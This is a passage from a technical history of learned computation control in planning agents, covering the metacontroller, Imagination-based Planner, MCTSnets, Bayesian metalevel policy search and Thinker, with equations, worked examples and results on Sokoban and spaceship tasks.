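A random number of simulated steps would be a useful control, since it varies between decisions without responding to their difficulty. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for language-model agents. Before each action, a small added layer chooses how many steps to simulate with a learned world model, and each simulated step reduces the reward. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this agent succeeded more often and used less computation than an agent that simulated a random number of steps.

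The comparison isn't clean, because the random lookahead was given to a policy trained only by imitating expert examples, while the adaptive agent was also trained with reinforcement learning. That extra training improved the agent's actions as well as its choice of lookahead, because Liu and colleagues use the same reward for both, including the penalty for lookahead. Without reinforcement learning, success on ALFWorld fell from 88.57% to 71.42%, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop was due to lookahead.

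### Two experts and the entropy bonus

Hamrick and colleagues gave the controller two experts, the interaction network and the plain network, and trained versions with many combinations of penalties for using each. Only 9% of these versions had a lower total loss than the best fixed-step agent, although a controller with two experts should in principle do at least as well as a controller with one, because it can ignore the second.

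The controllers learned to consult the interaction network for most of their steps, except in a few cases where it carried a much larger penalty than the plain network. They also still varied the number of steps with the task's difficulty. In *Agents that imagine and plan*, a summary for general readers, Pascanu, Weber and colleagues (2017) describe an agent with several models as learning "a meaningful trade-off" between quality and computation. The 9% figure supports a more modest claim, that the controller could usually pick the better expert but rarely gained from having both.

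The researchers blame this partly on an entropy bonus, which rewards the controller for spreading its probability evenly over the available choices. The bonus is useful because early in training the proposer suggests bad actions however many tests it gets, so consulting is penalized without improving the result. A controller trained on that experience would learn to act at once every time, and would never discover that consulting had become worthwhile after the proposer improved.

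However, the bonus stayed in place until the end of training. When consulting experts carries a very large penalty, the best policy is to act immediately every time, but the bonus discourages such a predictable policy. The controller therefore consults experts more often than it should, and sometimes chooses the worse one.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. As *The Policy Cliff* (2025) explains, the best policy under an entropy bonus takes each choice with a probability that depends smoothly on its value:

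$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(b)/\lambda}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected reward that follows from choice $a$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the bonus. (In a longer sequence, $Q$ also includes future bonuses.) Hamrick and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 in all their metacontroller experiments.

Suppose the controller has time for one last consultation, which would add 0.2 to the total loss. Without the bonus, the best policy never consults. With the bonus, it stops with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%, and adds 0.2 to the loss the rest of the time. If a second expert is available and consulting it would also add 0.2, the probability of stopping falls to $1/(1 + 2e^{-1})$, or about 58%, so the controller does worse just because it has another useless option.

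This may be why the bonus did more damage with two experts than with one. The single-expert controllers trained with the same bonus and still generally beat the fixed-step agents, although they too sometimes consulted too often when the penalty for doing so was high. But the calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that the rewards are on the same scale as the losses. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the balance between bonus and reward also depends on how training starts. More generally, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that rewarding entropy can make training settle on inferior policies in complex control problems.

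Hamrick and colleagues proposed reducing the bonus to zero over the course of training, which would keep the early exploration and remove the later distortion, but they left this for future work. Their explanation is therefore plausible but untested. They also noted, as a weakness of the experiment, that the interaction network was better than the plain network almost everywhere, so a lower penalty was the only real reason to consult the plain one. Two experts with different strengths would have given the controller more to gain from choosing well.

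### Planning more than one action

Most problems require a series of actions. In *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (2017), Pascanu, Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the metacontroller, extended it to such problems. They called the result the Imagination-based Planner.

The planner has the same basic parts, but a single world model replaces the set of experts. At each step, the computation controller chooses whether to act or to imagine. If it imagines, it can also choose whether to start from the real state or from one it has already imagined. The proposer then suggests an action for the chosen state, the world model predicts the next state and the reward, and the memory adds the result to a summary of the plan so far. If the controller chooses to act, the proposer suggests an action for the real state and the agent carries it out. The loop then starts again from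 the new real state.

Pascanu and colleagues compared three strategies, which differ only in the starting states they allow:

- In the one-step strategy, every imagined action starts from the real state. The agent can compare alternatives for its next action but cannot follow any of them further.
- In the n-step strategy, every imagined action starts from the state imagined last. The agent follows one line of events into the future but cannot go back to try another.
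- In the tree strategy, the controller may start from the real state or from any state imagined since the last real action.

For example, suppose the agent has imagined firing the ship's thrusters to the left, and the world model predicts the ship will drift towards a planet. A one-step planner can next imagine firing to the right from the ship's real position. An n-step planner can only imagine a second burst from the predicted position near the planet, while a tree planner can do either.

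A practical drawback of the full tree strategy is that the list of choices grows with every imagined state. For the spaceship experiments, the researchers restricted the controller to three choices: act, imagine from the real state, or imagine from the latest imagined state. They presumed that this would be easier to train, but the restricted controller cannot go back to an earlier imagined state and branch from there. The work on learned tree search that followed in 2018 examined how to choose freely among all the branches.

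Training followed the earlier design. The world model learned from real outcomes, the proposer and the memory learned from the task loss alone, and the computation controller used REINFORCE on the task loss plus a penalty for imagining. The proposer again received its gradients through a learned model, in this case the same world model the agent used for imagining.

### Three bursts of the thrusters

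The new spaceship task allowed up to three bursts, each followed by 11 time steps of drifting among five planets. Random noise added to each burst, in proportion to its strength, limited how precisely the agent could predict where the ship would go. The task loss combined the ship's final distance from the mothership with a penalty for the fuel that strong bursts used.

The one-step planner often used its first two bursts to reach open space, away from the planets, and the third to head for the mothership. When imagining actions carried no penalty, the task loss fell with each increase in the number of imagined actions allowed. The agents with no imagined actions had also used the world model during training to improve their proposer, so their worse results show that testing actions at the moment of decision helps beyond training with the model.

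As Pascanu and colleagues raised the penalty $\tau$ on imagining, the one-step planner imagined steadily less and its task loss rose. At high penalties it stopped imagining altogether. At the lowest penalties it used fewer than the six imagined actions allowed, which the researchers attributed to a small entropy bonus. In the metacontroller, the bonus instead caused too many simulations when the penalty was high. Both effects are expected because the bonus rewards unpredictability, and always simulating is as predictable as never simulating.

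In the comparison of strategies, the restricted tree did best, followed by the n-step planner and then the one-step planner. The restricted tree's lead was larger when it could imagine more steps. This held at both fuel prices the researchers tried.

The penalties in this comparison favoured planning ahead. Imagining carried no penalty before the first burst, and the penalty for each imagined step rose by 0.5 after every burst. An agent that could imagine all three bursts at the start could therefore avoid the later penalties. Pascanu, Weber and colleagues report that the agent did this, imagining a chain of actions early and then relying on the plan. The one-step planner cannot do so, because it never imagines more than one action ahead. The result doesn't establish how the strategies would rank if the penalty stayed constant.

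Long chains also accumulate errors, because each prediction starts from the one before, and $\tau$ does not account for this. Liu and colleagues measured these errors in their language-model agents by comparing imagined states with real ones. Accuracy fell as lookahead lengthened, and success on the tasks peaked at three steps and then declined. A controller that learns from the real outcome can take such errors into account without anyone measuring them, because an unreliable chain leads to worse actions and so to a lower reward.

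### Finding the goal in a maze

The planner's second set of experiments, which Pascanu and colleagues call preliminary, used small mazes and a perfect world model. The agent stored one set of action values for each maze, and the goal could be in any of several places. The best it could do without imagination was head for the nearest possible goal every time, but imagination allowed it to find out where the goal was before moving.

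The first experiment used a single maze with four possible goals. The agent had trained on three of them and, given enough imagined steps, also found the fourth. This is not evidence about learned control, however, because the researchers replaced the computation controller with a fixed rule that always extended the most promising end of the search tree.

The second experiment did use a learned controller, a single network shared by all the mazes, which required different kinds of search. In a maze with two possible goals, the agent could not tell which goal was real from a single imagined step, so it had to follow a longer path. In a maze with four possible goals, an agent that could only continue along a single path would run out of steps before it had checked enough places. The layout of the walls was related to the number of possible goals, which gave the controller a clue about how to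 search.

The tree planner could adapt its search to the maze, and its average reward was about 25% closer to the optimum than that of either the one-step or the n-step planner. All three were allowed four imagined steps per action. The researchers had built in the regularity on purpose, so the result shows that a controller can learn to exploit such a pattern, but not how often real problems contain one.

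The tree was again the restricted kind, so if two promising paths shared their first few squares, the agent had to imagine those squares twice. As a partial remedy, the researchers let each imagined step cover a fixed sequence of moves. In larger, seven-by-seven mazes, sequences of two or four moves worked better than single moves, possibly because the controller had to make fewer choices before it received any useful reward.

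### When planning takes the agent's own time

In both 2017 systems, the environment does not change while the agent thinks, and the researchers set a penalty for thinking that has no fixed relation to the task. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) measured both thinking and acting in time. Each action takes one unit, and computing a plan of $k$ steps takes a further $0.5k$ units. The agent aims to reach a goal in the least total time. Labiosa and Hanna criticise earlier methods, including the metacontroller, for assuming that planning takes no longer than reacting. That is a little unfair to the metacontroller, which was penalised for every consultation, though the penalty was not measured in time.

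The controller chooses between a fast network that reacts immediately and a planner that simulates a short, medium or long way ahead. The fast network is reliable only in situations like those in its training. The controller receives a score for how uncertain the fast network is, the distance to the goal, and its own previous choice, along with a short history of all three. It doesn't receive direct observations of the environment, because it would then be unreliable in the same unfamiliar situations as the fast network.

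On five navigation and robotics tasks, the controller did better than any fixed strategy. In a box-pushing puzzle, it averaged 24.3 units of time, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed plan length and 133 for always reacting. In a continuous navigation task, it was only slightly faster, at 39.6 units against 41.2. Removing the history raised its average time over the five tasks from 24.1 to 43.5 units, and removing the uncertainty score raised it to 36.8.

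Like the 2017 researchers, Labiosa and Hanna varied the penalty for planning. As the penalty rose, the controller planned less often, but the proportions of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. They conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan. A controller that weighed each plan against its penalty might have dropped the long plans first, since those incurred the largest penalty.

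In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the fast network kept learning from the planner's actions, and the controller planned less and less until it only reacted. This is the right response when more computation no longer improves the decision. The controller did not need information about why the fast network had improved, because the uncertainty score had fallen. However, the planner used a perfect world model in all the experiments, so they do not test whether the controller could learn to avoid planning where the model is wrong.

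### How much the two controllers decide

The scope questions have similar answers for both of the 2017 systems, except for the horizon and what follows from it.

| Question | Metacontroller | Imagination-based Planner |
|---|---|---|
| What does the controller observe? | The scene, the goal, and a summary of the actions tested and the predictions made | The current state and a summary of all the real and imagined steps so far |
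| What can it choose? | To execute the next suggestion, or to test it with one of the experts | To act, or to imagine from the real state or the latest imagined one (in the full design, from any state imagined since the last action) |
| What is it rewarded for? | A low task loss in the world and low charges for consultations | The same, added up over the episode |
| Over what horizon? | One action, after at most ten consultations | The whole episode, which in the spaceship task means up to three actions |
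| How do its choices reach the world? | They set when the agent acts and what the proposer has learned by then | The same, and each action also changes the state in which the controller makes its next choice |

In both systems, the proposer picks the action, and the computation controller affects the result only by deciding which tests the proposer can learn from and when to stop testing. These decisions can still have a large effect. With five planets and the true simulator, they account for the whole difference between a loss of 0.583 and one of 0.0683.

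The metacontroller's agent takes only one action, so its computation controller's choices can't affect later ones. The planner's agent takes several, so a choice its controller makes that looks poor at the time can lead to a better result later. For example, the controller may imagine a third burst before the agent has fired the first, because imagining will be penalized more heavily afterwards. Its reward also depends on the ship's final position, so REINFORCE strengthens any pattern of choices that improves that position, including patterns that work by changing which situations the controller faces next.

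## Learning where a tree search looks: MCTSnets, 2018

In practice, the Imagination-based Planner's learned controller could branch from only two starting points. Board-game programs had been branching freely since 2006, using Monte Carlo tree search with hand-written formulas for choosing branches. In 2018, researchers at Google's DeepMind replaced those formulas with networks and trained one of the networks by policy gradient to decide where to search.

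### The four phases of Monte Carlo tree search

The search builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each branch is a move, and each node is the position that the move leads to. For every move $a$ that the program has tried from a position $s$, it stores a visit count $N(s,a)$ and an average result $Q(s,a)$. It then runs a series of simulations, each with four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the root, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
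2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree as a new node.
3. Evaluation: it estimates how good the new position is.
4. Backup: it returns along the path to the root and updates the count and the average of every move on the way.

Early programs evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the "Monte Carlo" in the name comes from these random moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer version that gets the estimate immediately from a value network, which is trained to predict how well things will go from a given position.

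The backup is a running average,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \frac{R - Q(s,a)}{N(s,a)+1},$$

where $R$ is the reward collected from that move onwards plus the estimated value of the new position. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it has visited most often from the root.

The selection phase is where the program decides what to compute next. UCT, the best-known rule, picks the move with the highest value of

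$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position and $c$ is a constant that someone has to choose. Suppose the program has visited a position ten times, once to evaluate it, seven times to try move A and twice to try move B. A has an average of 0.6 and B an average of 0.4. With $c = 1$, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.47, so the program looks at the neglected move B. With $c = 0.2$, A scores 0.71 and B scores 0.61, and the program goes back to A. A related rule, PUCT, also uses a policy prior, which is a network's guess, before any search, at how likely each move is to be good.

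According to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), selection still relies on rules of this kind, which use value estimates, visit counts and often a prior. The paper cites Grill and colleagues, who showed that the UCT and PUCT formulas spread visits roughly as if solving an explicit optimisation problem. In their experiments, choosing moves directly from the solution to that problem worked better than using the formulas.

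### Learning to interpret simulations

A program can also learn to interpret its simulations while a fixed rule decides which ones to run. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent and tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Each level had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid, in a newly generated layout.

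Before each move, the agent runs one simulation for every possible action. Each simulation starts with that action and continues for a few steps, with a small network choosing the later actions. Weber and colleagues trained this network to imitate the agent's own behaviour, so that the simulations would resemble what the agent was likely to do. A second network summarises each whole simulated sequence. The agent then chooses its move using these summaries and a direct view of the real scene.

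With five-step simulations, the agent solved 85% of levels. An ordinary network without simulations solved less than 60%, and a larger one solved 70%. With 15-step simulations, the agent solved more than 90% but ran much more slowly. As a control, the researchers replaced the world model with one that returned the current picture unchanged. This agent had as many trainable weights and did as much computation but performed far worse, so the gain came from the content of the simulations.

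The agent did about as well when given a poor world model, whose predicted pictures had missing or duplicate objects after a few steps. A simpler agent, which scored each action by adding the predicted rewards to the estimated value of the last state, did far worse with the poor model than with the original one. The network that read the sequences had apparently learned to ignore their unreliable parts.

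The agent solved 87% of levels with about 1,400 calls to its world model per level, while Monte Carlo tree search with a perfect simulator needed about 25,000 to solve as many. But the agent has no computation controller, because it runs the same number of simulations, of the same length, in every position. Weber and colleagues suggested that the agent could improve further if it were trained to choose simulated actions that make better use of the model.

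### What MCTSnet replaces

In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) trained a system, MCTSnet, to choose which simulations to run and to interpret their results. MCTSnet keeps the four phases of the tree search but replaces the formulas inside them.

| Part of the search | Monte Carlo tree search | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| What a node stores | A visit count and an average result for each move | A vector, which is a list of 128 numbers |
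| How a simulation picks its moves | A formula such as UCT | The simulation policy, a network that reads the node's vector |
| How the search evaluates a new position | Random play or a value network | An embedding network, which turns the position into its first vector |
| How results travel back to the root | A running average | A backup network |
| How the search picks the real move | The most visited move | A readout network, which turns the root's vector into a probability for each move |

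A vector can store more than an average, which only records how good a move has looked so far. Nobody specifies what the vector's numbers should mean, but through training they can come to represent any useful information, such as which box is blocking a corridor.

The backup network updates the vector $h_s$ of a position after a simulation has passed through it:

$$h_s \leftarrow h_s + g(\phi)\,f(\phi), \qquad \phi = (h_s, h_{s'}, r, a).$$

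Here $a$ is the move that the simulation made, $r$ is the reward for it, and $h_{s'}$ is the updated vector of the next position. The network $f$ computes a change, and the gate $g$, a number between 0 and 1, scales it. The running average similarly adds a correction, $R - Q$, multiplied by a step size, $1/(N+1)$, but in MCTSnet training determines both. The gate also keeps the search stable. Guez and colleagues found that a plain network without the gate did worse with 10 simulations and became numerically unstable with more than 25.

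The simulation policy is the computation controller. In its simplest form it sees only the vector of the current node. In the version that worked best, it also sees the vectors of the positions one move further on, and it combines two scores for each move:

$$\psi(s,a) = w_0\,\psi_p(s,a) + w_1\,u(h_s, h_{s'}).$$

The first score, $\psi_p$, is the logarithm of the move's probability under a policy prior. The second comes from a small network, $u$, that compares the two vectors. The weights $w_0$ and $w_1$ set how much each score counts. The policy then samples a move with probability proportional to $e^{\psi(s,a)}$.

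Every simulation still starts at the root, adds one position and backs up along the same path, so the policy controls only the route. Results reach a node only from the positions below it, so the root's vector can summarise the whole search, but a vector deeper in the tree contains nothing about other branches. Hay and colleagues had shown that the best next computation can depend on options that the computation is not about. The simulation policy can take this into account when it picks the first move of a simulation, but not when it picks later moves.

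### Training on another search's moves

Guez and colleagues trained MCTSnet to imitate a slow search rather than letting it learn by playing. They first ran an ordinary tree search with a value network, using about 2,000 simulations per move, and recorded 250,000 attempts at different levels. This search solved about 92% of them. MCTSnet then learned to predict the move $a^*$ that the slow search had made in each recorded position $s$. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches that move, so a better move would count as an error.

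Let $\mathbf{z}$ stand for all the random choices that the simulation policy makes during one search. The loss is the negative log-probability of the labelled move, averaged over these choices:

$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a^* \mid s, \mathbf{z})\big].$$

Its gradient has two parts, one for each way that a weight can affect the result:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{z}}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a^* \mid s, \mathbf{z}) + \log p_\theta(a^* \mid s, \mathbf{z})\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\mathbf{z} \mid s; \theta_s)\Big].$$

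The first part of the gradient treats the search tree as fixed and uses backpropagation to train the embedding, backup and readout networks to produce a better answer from it. The second part uses REINFORCE to train the simulation policy, whose weights are $\theta_s$. The reward is $\log p_\theta(a^* \mid s, \mathbf{z})$, so the policy learns to favour searches that leave the readout network confident in the labelled move. The researchers also added an entropy bonus.

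This reward is almost entirely for accuracy. It has no term for solving the level, and each recorded position is treated as a separate problem, so the controller's horizon is a single prediction. As with most network gates, the controller earns nothing for making a wrong move look attractive.

The reward doesn't penalize computation either. The researchers set the number of simulations, $M$, and the policy has no action for stopping. MCTSnet therefore addresses only half of Hay and colleagues' objection to UCT, since it learns where to look but not for how long. Networks trained with more simulations generally reached better results after less training, with no penalty to offset that benefit. Adding a stopping decision would have been fairly simple, because the readout network can produce an answer after any simulation.

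### Which simulation deserves the credit?

REINFORCE is especially noisy in a search like this. If every simulation goes one move deeper than the last, 25 simulations involve 300 choices that share one final reward. That reward is a log-probability, which is never above zero, so without a baseline each update makes the sampled choices less likely. Training favors good searches only because it reduces the probability of their choices less than for bad searches, and this difference takes many examples to emerge.

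Guez and colleagues reduced the noise by reading out an answer after every simulation and measuring its loss. Let $\ell_m$ be the loss after simulation $m$, with $\ell_0$ set to zero. The reward for simulation $m$ is the amount by which it lowered the loss, $\bar r_m = \ell_{m-1} - \ell_m$. These rewards add up to $-\ell_M$, so splitting the final reward in this way leaves the total unchanged. The credit for the choices in simulation $m$ is then

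$$R_m^{\gamma} = \bar r_m + \gamma\,\bar r_{m+1} + \gamma^2\,\bar r_{m+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later improvements count. In the gradient, $R_m^{\gamma}$ replaces the shared final reward for each simulation's choices. (The paper prints the resulting formula with the wrong sign on the policy term. Taken literally, it would train the policy to search badly.)

Suppose a search of three simulations has losses of 1.2, 1.5 and 0.7, which correspond to probabilities of about 30%, 22% and 50% for the labelled move.

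| Simulation | Loss afterwards | Reward | Credit, γ = 0 | Credit, γ = 0.5 | Credit, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.15 | −0.7 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

The first row has no effect on the policy, because the first simulation only evaluates the root and involves no choices. The second simulation made the answer worse, perhaps because it explored a route that only looked promising, but it may also have added a position to the tree that the third simulation needed. With $\gamma = 0$, the second simulation gets a credit of −0.3, so training discourages it. Its credit rises to +0.5 with $\gamma = 1$, which includes the third simulation's improvement in full, so training encourages it. The credit changes sign at $\gamma = 0.375$. Plain REINFORCE would give the second and third simulations −0.7 each, even though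 the third improved the answer.

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 treats each simulation as if it were the last, which Guez and colleagues link to Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. Setting it to 1 gives the right credit on average, but each simulation's credit then includes random variation from all the later ones. In the experiments, values below 1 did better than 1, though the advantage shrank late in training without disappearing. The theory of 1988 to 2012 treats short-sightedness as an error, but a moderate amount of it helped here because a controller that learns from samples also has to deal with noise.

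### Sokoban with 25 simulations

Guez and colleagues tested the trained network by letting it play new Sokoban levels, again with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. MCTSnet and the ordinary searches both used the true rules of the game as their simulator, with 25 simulations before each move:

| Search | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search with a value network | About 30% |
| The same kind of search with a value network and a policy prior | About 65% |
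| MCTSnet | 84 ± 1% |

The search with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations as MCTSnet, roughly 500 per move, to match it. These figures don't measure time, and each MCTSnet simulation also runs the backup network at every step of the path. Still, MCTSnet came within about eight percentage points of the search that supplied its labels, using one-eightieth of the simulations.

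MCTSnet's result is also close to the 87% that the imagination-augmented agents achieved, but the two are hard to compare. Weber and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning on about a billion steps of play, and it had to work from pictures with a learned world model. MCTSnet learned from labelled moves, with about a tenth as many steps, and had the exact level layout and a perfect simulator.

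### How much the learned search contributed

MCTSnet differs from ordinary tree search in several ways at once, so the headline comparison doesn't show how much a learned choice of simulations is worth. Guez and colleagues ran four further comparisons, which they plot as curves:

- With a sham simulator that never changed the position, the network did worse, even when it had the same number of weights and could do the same amount of computation. MCTSnet therefore uses what it finds in the simulated positions.
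- With a simulation policy that picked moves at random, the network still performed reasonably well, because it could learn to interpret whatever the search came across.
- A simple simulation policy trained with plain REINFORCE did better than the random one. The version with the policy prior and $\gamma$ below 1 did better again, and was the best overall.
- A simulation policy that only copied the prior, with $w_1$ set to zero, also did well but did not match the best one.

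The last comparison matters most for judging the controller. The prior is a small network that learned to predict the slow search's moves without searching. A policy that copies it simulates the moves that seem good, much like the imitating network in the imagination-augmented agents, and is not rewarded for finding useful information. Since this policy came close to the best result, REINFORCE can have added only a modest improvement.

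The figures for ordinary search also suggest that learned search control was not the main cause of MCTSnet's lead. MCTSnet beat search with a value network by 54 percentage points, but adding a policy prior to that search closed 35 of them. Most of the gap therefore came from having a prior estimate of which moves are plausible, which MCTSnet also had. The remaining 19 points are the combined effect of its learned memory, backup, readout and search control. Because the copied prior did nearly as well as the trained policy, most of the 19 probably came from the memory, backup and readout. Guez and colleagues likewise credit MCTSnet's lead over ordinary search to its vectors, which carry more information than counts and averages. This split is rough because it combines results from separate experiments, but that is unlikely to change the conclusion.

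Mittal and Lee (2024), in the later *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, trained a tree search together with its world model, using recorded play. The search runs for ten steps. At each step it expands one position at the edge of the tree, favouring those at the end of paths with a high predicted reward. It then outputs a value estimate for each possible action. The training loss mostly measures how far these estimates are from the recorded results, and a policy gradient rewards each step for reducing that loss. To reduce the noise in this gradient, Mittal and Lee borrowed MCTSnet's method of splitting the final loss into step-by-step changes.

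One test was a navigation task in which a robot must leave a hall. The robot trained in halls with two exits and was tested in halls with one. Another test used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. The Procgen score is the average lead over a network without search, measured in standard deviations.

| Version | Navigation, one exit | Procgen score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.3% | 0.31 |
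| Policy gradient without the step-by-step split | 98.5% | 0.28 |
| No policy gradient for the search | 97.7% | 0.29 |
| Same search, but with its parts trained separately | 86.9% | 0.11 |

Training the search with a policy gradient added 1.6 percentage points in navigation and 0.02 on Procgen. Without the split, the policy gradient did not help on Procgen. Training the world model and the value estimates together with the search had a much larger effect, and it also kept longer searches from hurting performance. When Mittal and Lee raised the number of steps from 10 to 50 without retraining, the jointly trained system stayed above 99%, while the separately trained one fell from 86.9% to 80.4%, presumably because its prediction errors accumulated.

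Without the policy gradient, the search still went where the predicted reward was high, and those predictions kept improving through ordinary backpropagation. The experiment therefore measures how much a system gains by learning which computations are useful when it already looks at the options that seem best, and in these tasks the gain was small.

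## Learned metareasoning and agents that operate a simulator, 2018 to 2026

MCTSnet learned where to search, but its designers still set the number of simulations, and a separate network chose the real move. Before later researchers removed both limits, one group returned to the decision theory of Hay and colleagues and asked how little a controller needs to learn if it starts from good formulas.

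### A formula with four learned weights

The value of a computation is hard to calculate exactly but fairly easy to bound. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway, Sayan Gul and colleagues start from two limits. Before costs, a computation is worth at least the gain from deciding immediately afterwards, and no sequence of computations can gain more than knowing everything would. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value of a computation $c$ under the current beliefs $b$ as a weighted mix:

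$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\mathrm{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\mathrm{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\tau.$$

- $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ is the expected improvement in the decision if the system runs $c$ and then decides.
- $\mathrm{VPI}$ is the expected improvement from perfect information about everything.
- $\mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}}$ is the expected improvement from perfect information about only the quantities relevant to $c$. The designer specifies which ones count as relevant.
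- $\tau$ is the computation cost.

The first three weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth lies between 1 and the largest number of computations allowed, since a first computation may be useful only if the system also runs others. The controller runs the computation with the highest score and stops when no score is positive.

In the two-bit problem, $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ for the first bit is 0 and $\mathrm{VPI}$ is 0.25. With all the weight on $\mathrm{VOI}_1$ and $w_4 = 1$, the score is −0.05 and the controller stops, as the myopic policy does. With all the weight on $\mathrm{VPI}$ and $w_4 = 2$, the score is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which happens to be the exact value of opening the first bit. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the weights as setting how far the controller relies on the myopic value rather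 than on less short-sighted estimates.

Only three of the weights can vary freely, so the method can use Bayesian optimisation instead of a policy gradient. It runs a thousand or more practice episodes with one setting of the weights and records the average reward. It then fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next setting.

Callaway and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem. In the first, the system gathers noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question and chooses when to answer. The learned controller came within 5.2% of the optimal policy at every computation penalty and beat the myopic policy by 20% on average, excluding penalties at which one observation is enough. The second problem is a choice among two to five options of unknown quality, with at most 25 steps. In the third, the system plans a path through a tree whose rewards are hidden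 until it takes a penalty to reveal them.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning in a tree, per action |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.660 | Too slow for the larger trees |
| Blinkered policy (a recursive version for trees) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 | Not tested |
| As many computations as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

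On trees small enough to solve exactly, the learned controller reached 98.4% of the optimum. Its lead over the myopic policy came from settings where the penalty for each computation was low. In the choice among options, the lead disappeared once the penalty reached about 0.03, because a second computation was then rarely worthwhile.

The deep Q-network's result is the most relevant to the neural controllers in the rest of this history. The deep Q-network is a general-purpose network that learns the value of each choice from experience. It trained on more than five times as many episodes as the four-weight formula, but did worse than the myopic rule, which learns nothing. Most of the formula's success therefore comes from its features, which already contain a good deal of decision theory.

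A controller also takes time to run, and its choices have to improve the result enough to make up for that time. Callaway and colleagues imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours and one supercomputer, who must decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty for failing to evacuate a stricken city was 20 times the penalty for an evacuation. The controller took one to three milliseconds to choose each weather simulation, which then took between 15 minutes and 16 hours to run. It did better than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. In a follow-up with unrealistically fast simulations, the controller often did better than equal division even with half as many simulations, but it did worse when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

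The method still needs an exact probability model, and the time to compute $\mathrm{VPI}$ exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities. Both limitations make it poorly suited to video games and learned simulators.

### A simulator inside the environment

Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, gave up the formulas and changed the environment instead. They wrapped each game in a learned world model, so that the agent's ordinary list of actions also works on the simulator. Any reinforcement-learning method can then train the agent on the enlarged game. For each real move, the agent goes through 20 steps:

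1. The world model starts from the current real state.
2. For 19 steps, the policy picks an action to imagine. The world model predicts the next state and the reward, estimates how good that state is, and suggests what to do there.
3. With each imagined action, the policy also chooses whether to continue from the predicted state or reset to the real one. After five imagined actions in a row, a reset is compulsory, because long predictions may be inaccurate.
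4. On the twentieth step, the policy's action goes to the real game.

The agent can return to an earlier branch only by resetting and repeating the moves that lead there, which uses up steps. This restriction keeps the list of choices short, unlike in the full tree version of the Imagination-based Planner.

At every step the agent receives a summary of the search. For both the real state and the current imagined one, the summary contains the model's value estimate, its suggested actions, and "hints" about each possible next action. The hints are how often the agent has tried that action and the average and highest return that followed. The suggestions come from a base policy, which learns to predict without searching which real actions the agent will take. The agent also receives the world model's internal activity and has a memory.

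The agent receives the game's reward only for the real step, not for imagined ones. This prevents it from learning to exploit errors in the model, as agents trained on imagined rewards can. The reward also includes no penalty for computation, since the agent cannot change the number of steps.

Chung and colleagues worried that such rare rewards would make planning hard to learn, so they added a planning reward, which the agent receives whenever an imagined action raises the best predicted return found so far. They gave it only for imagined steps, because an agent that could earn it with real moves might stand still in the game and imagine a good plan over and over. They reduced it to zero over training. The planning reward made very little difference, and they suggest the likely reason is that the actor-critic training method already supplies a similar signal. Its critic estimates future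 reward at each step, and that estimate can rise as soon as the agent imagines a good plan.

### Sokoban, and how much the search contributed

Thinker solved 88% of Sokoban levels with four boxes each after 20 million frames of play and 95% after 50 million, not counting imagined steps. The same training method without the simulator reached about 57%. The closest competitor was DRC, a recurrent network with no world model, which solved 80% and 93% at the same points in its original paper. On the same workstation, training took about seven days for Thinker, two for DRC and one for the agent without a simulator.

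Chung and colleagues then removed or changed the parts one at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No hints | Slower learning and a slightly worse result |
| No memory | Little effect |
| Neither hints nor memory | The agent fails to learn to plan |
| No base policy or value estimates | The agent fails to learn |
| Random imagined actions | Much worse |
| No planning reward | No significant effect |
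| Up to ten imagined actions in a row | Slower at first, about the same in the end |

The agent did as well with 10 steps per move as with 20. It relies on a lot of help, because it cannot learn to plan from predicted states alone.

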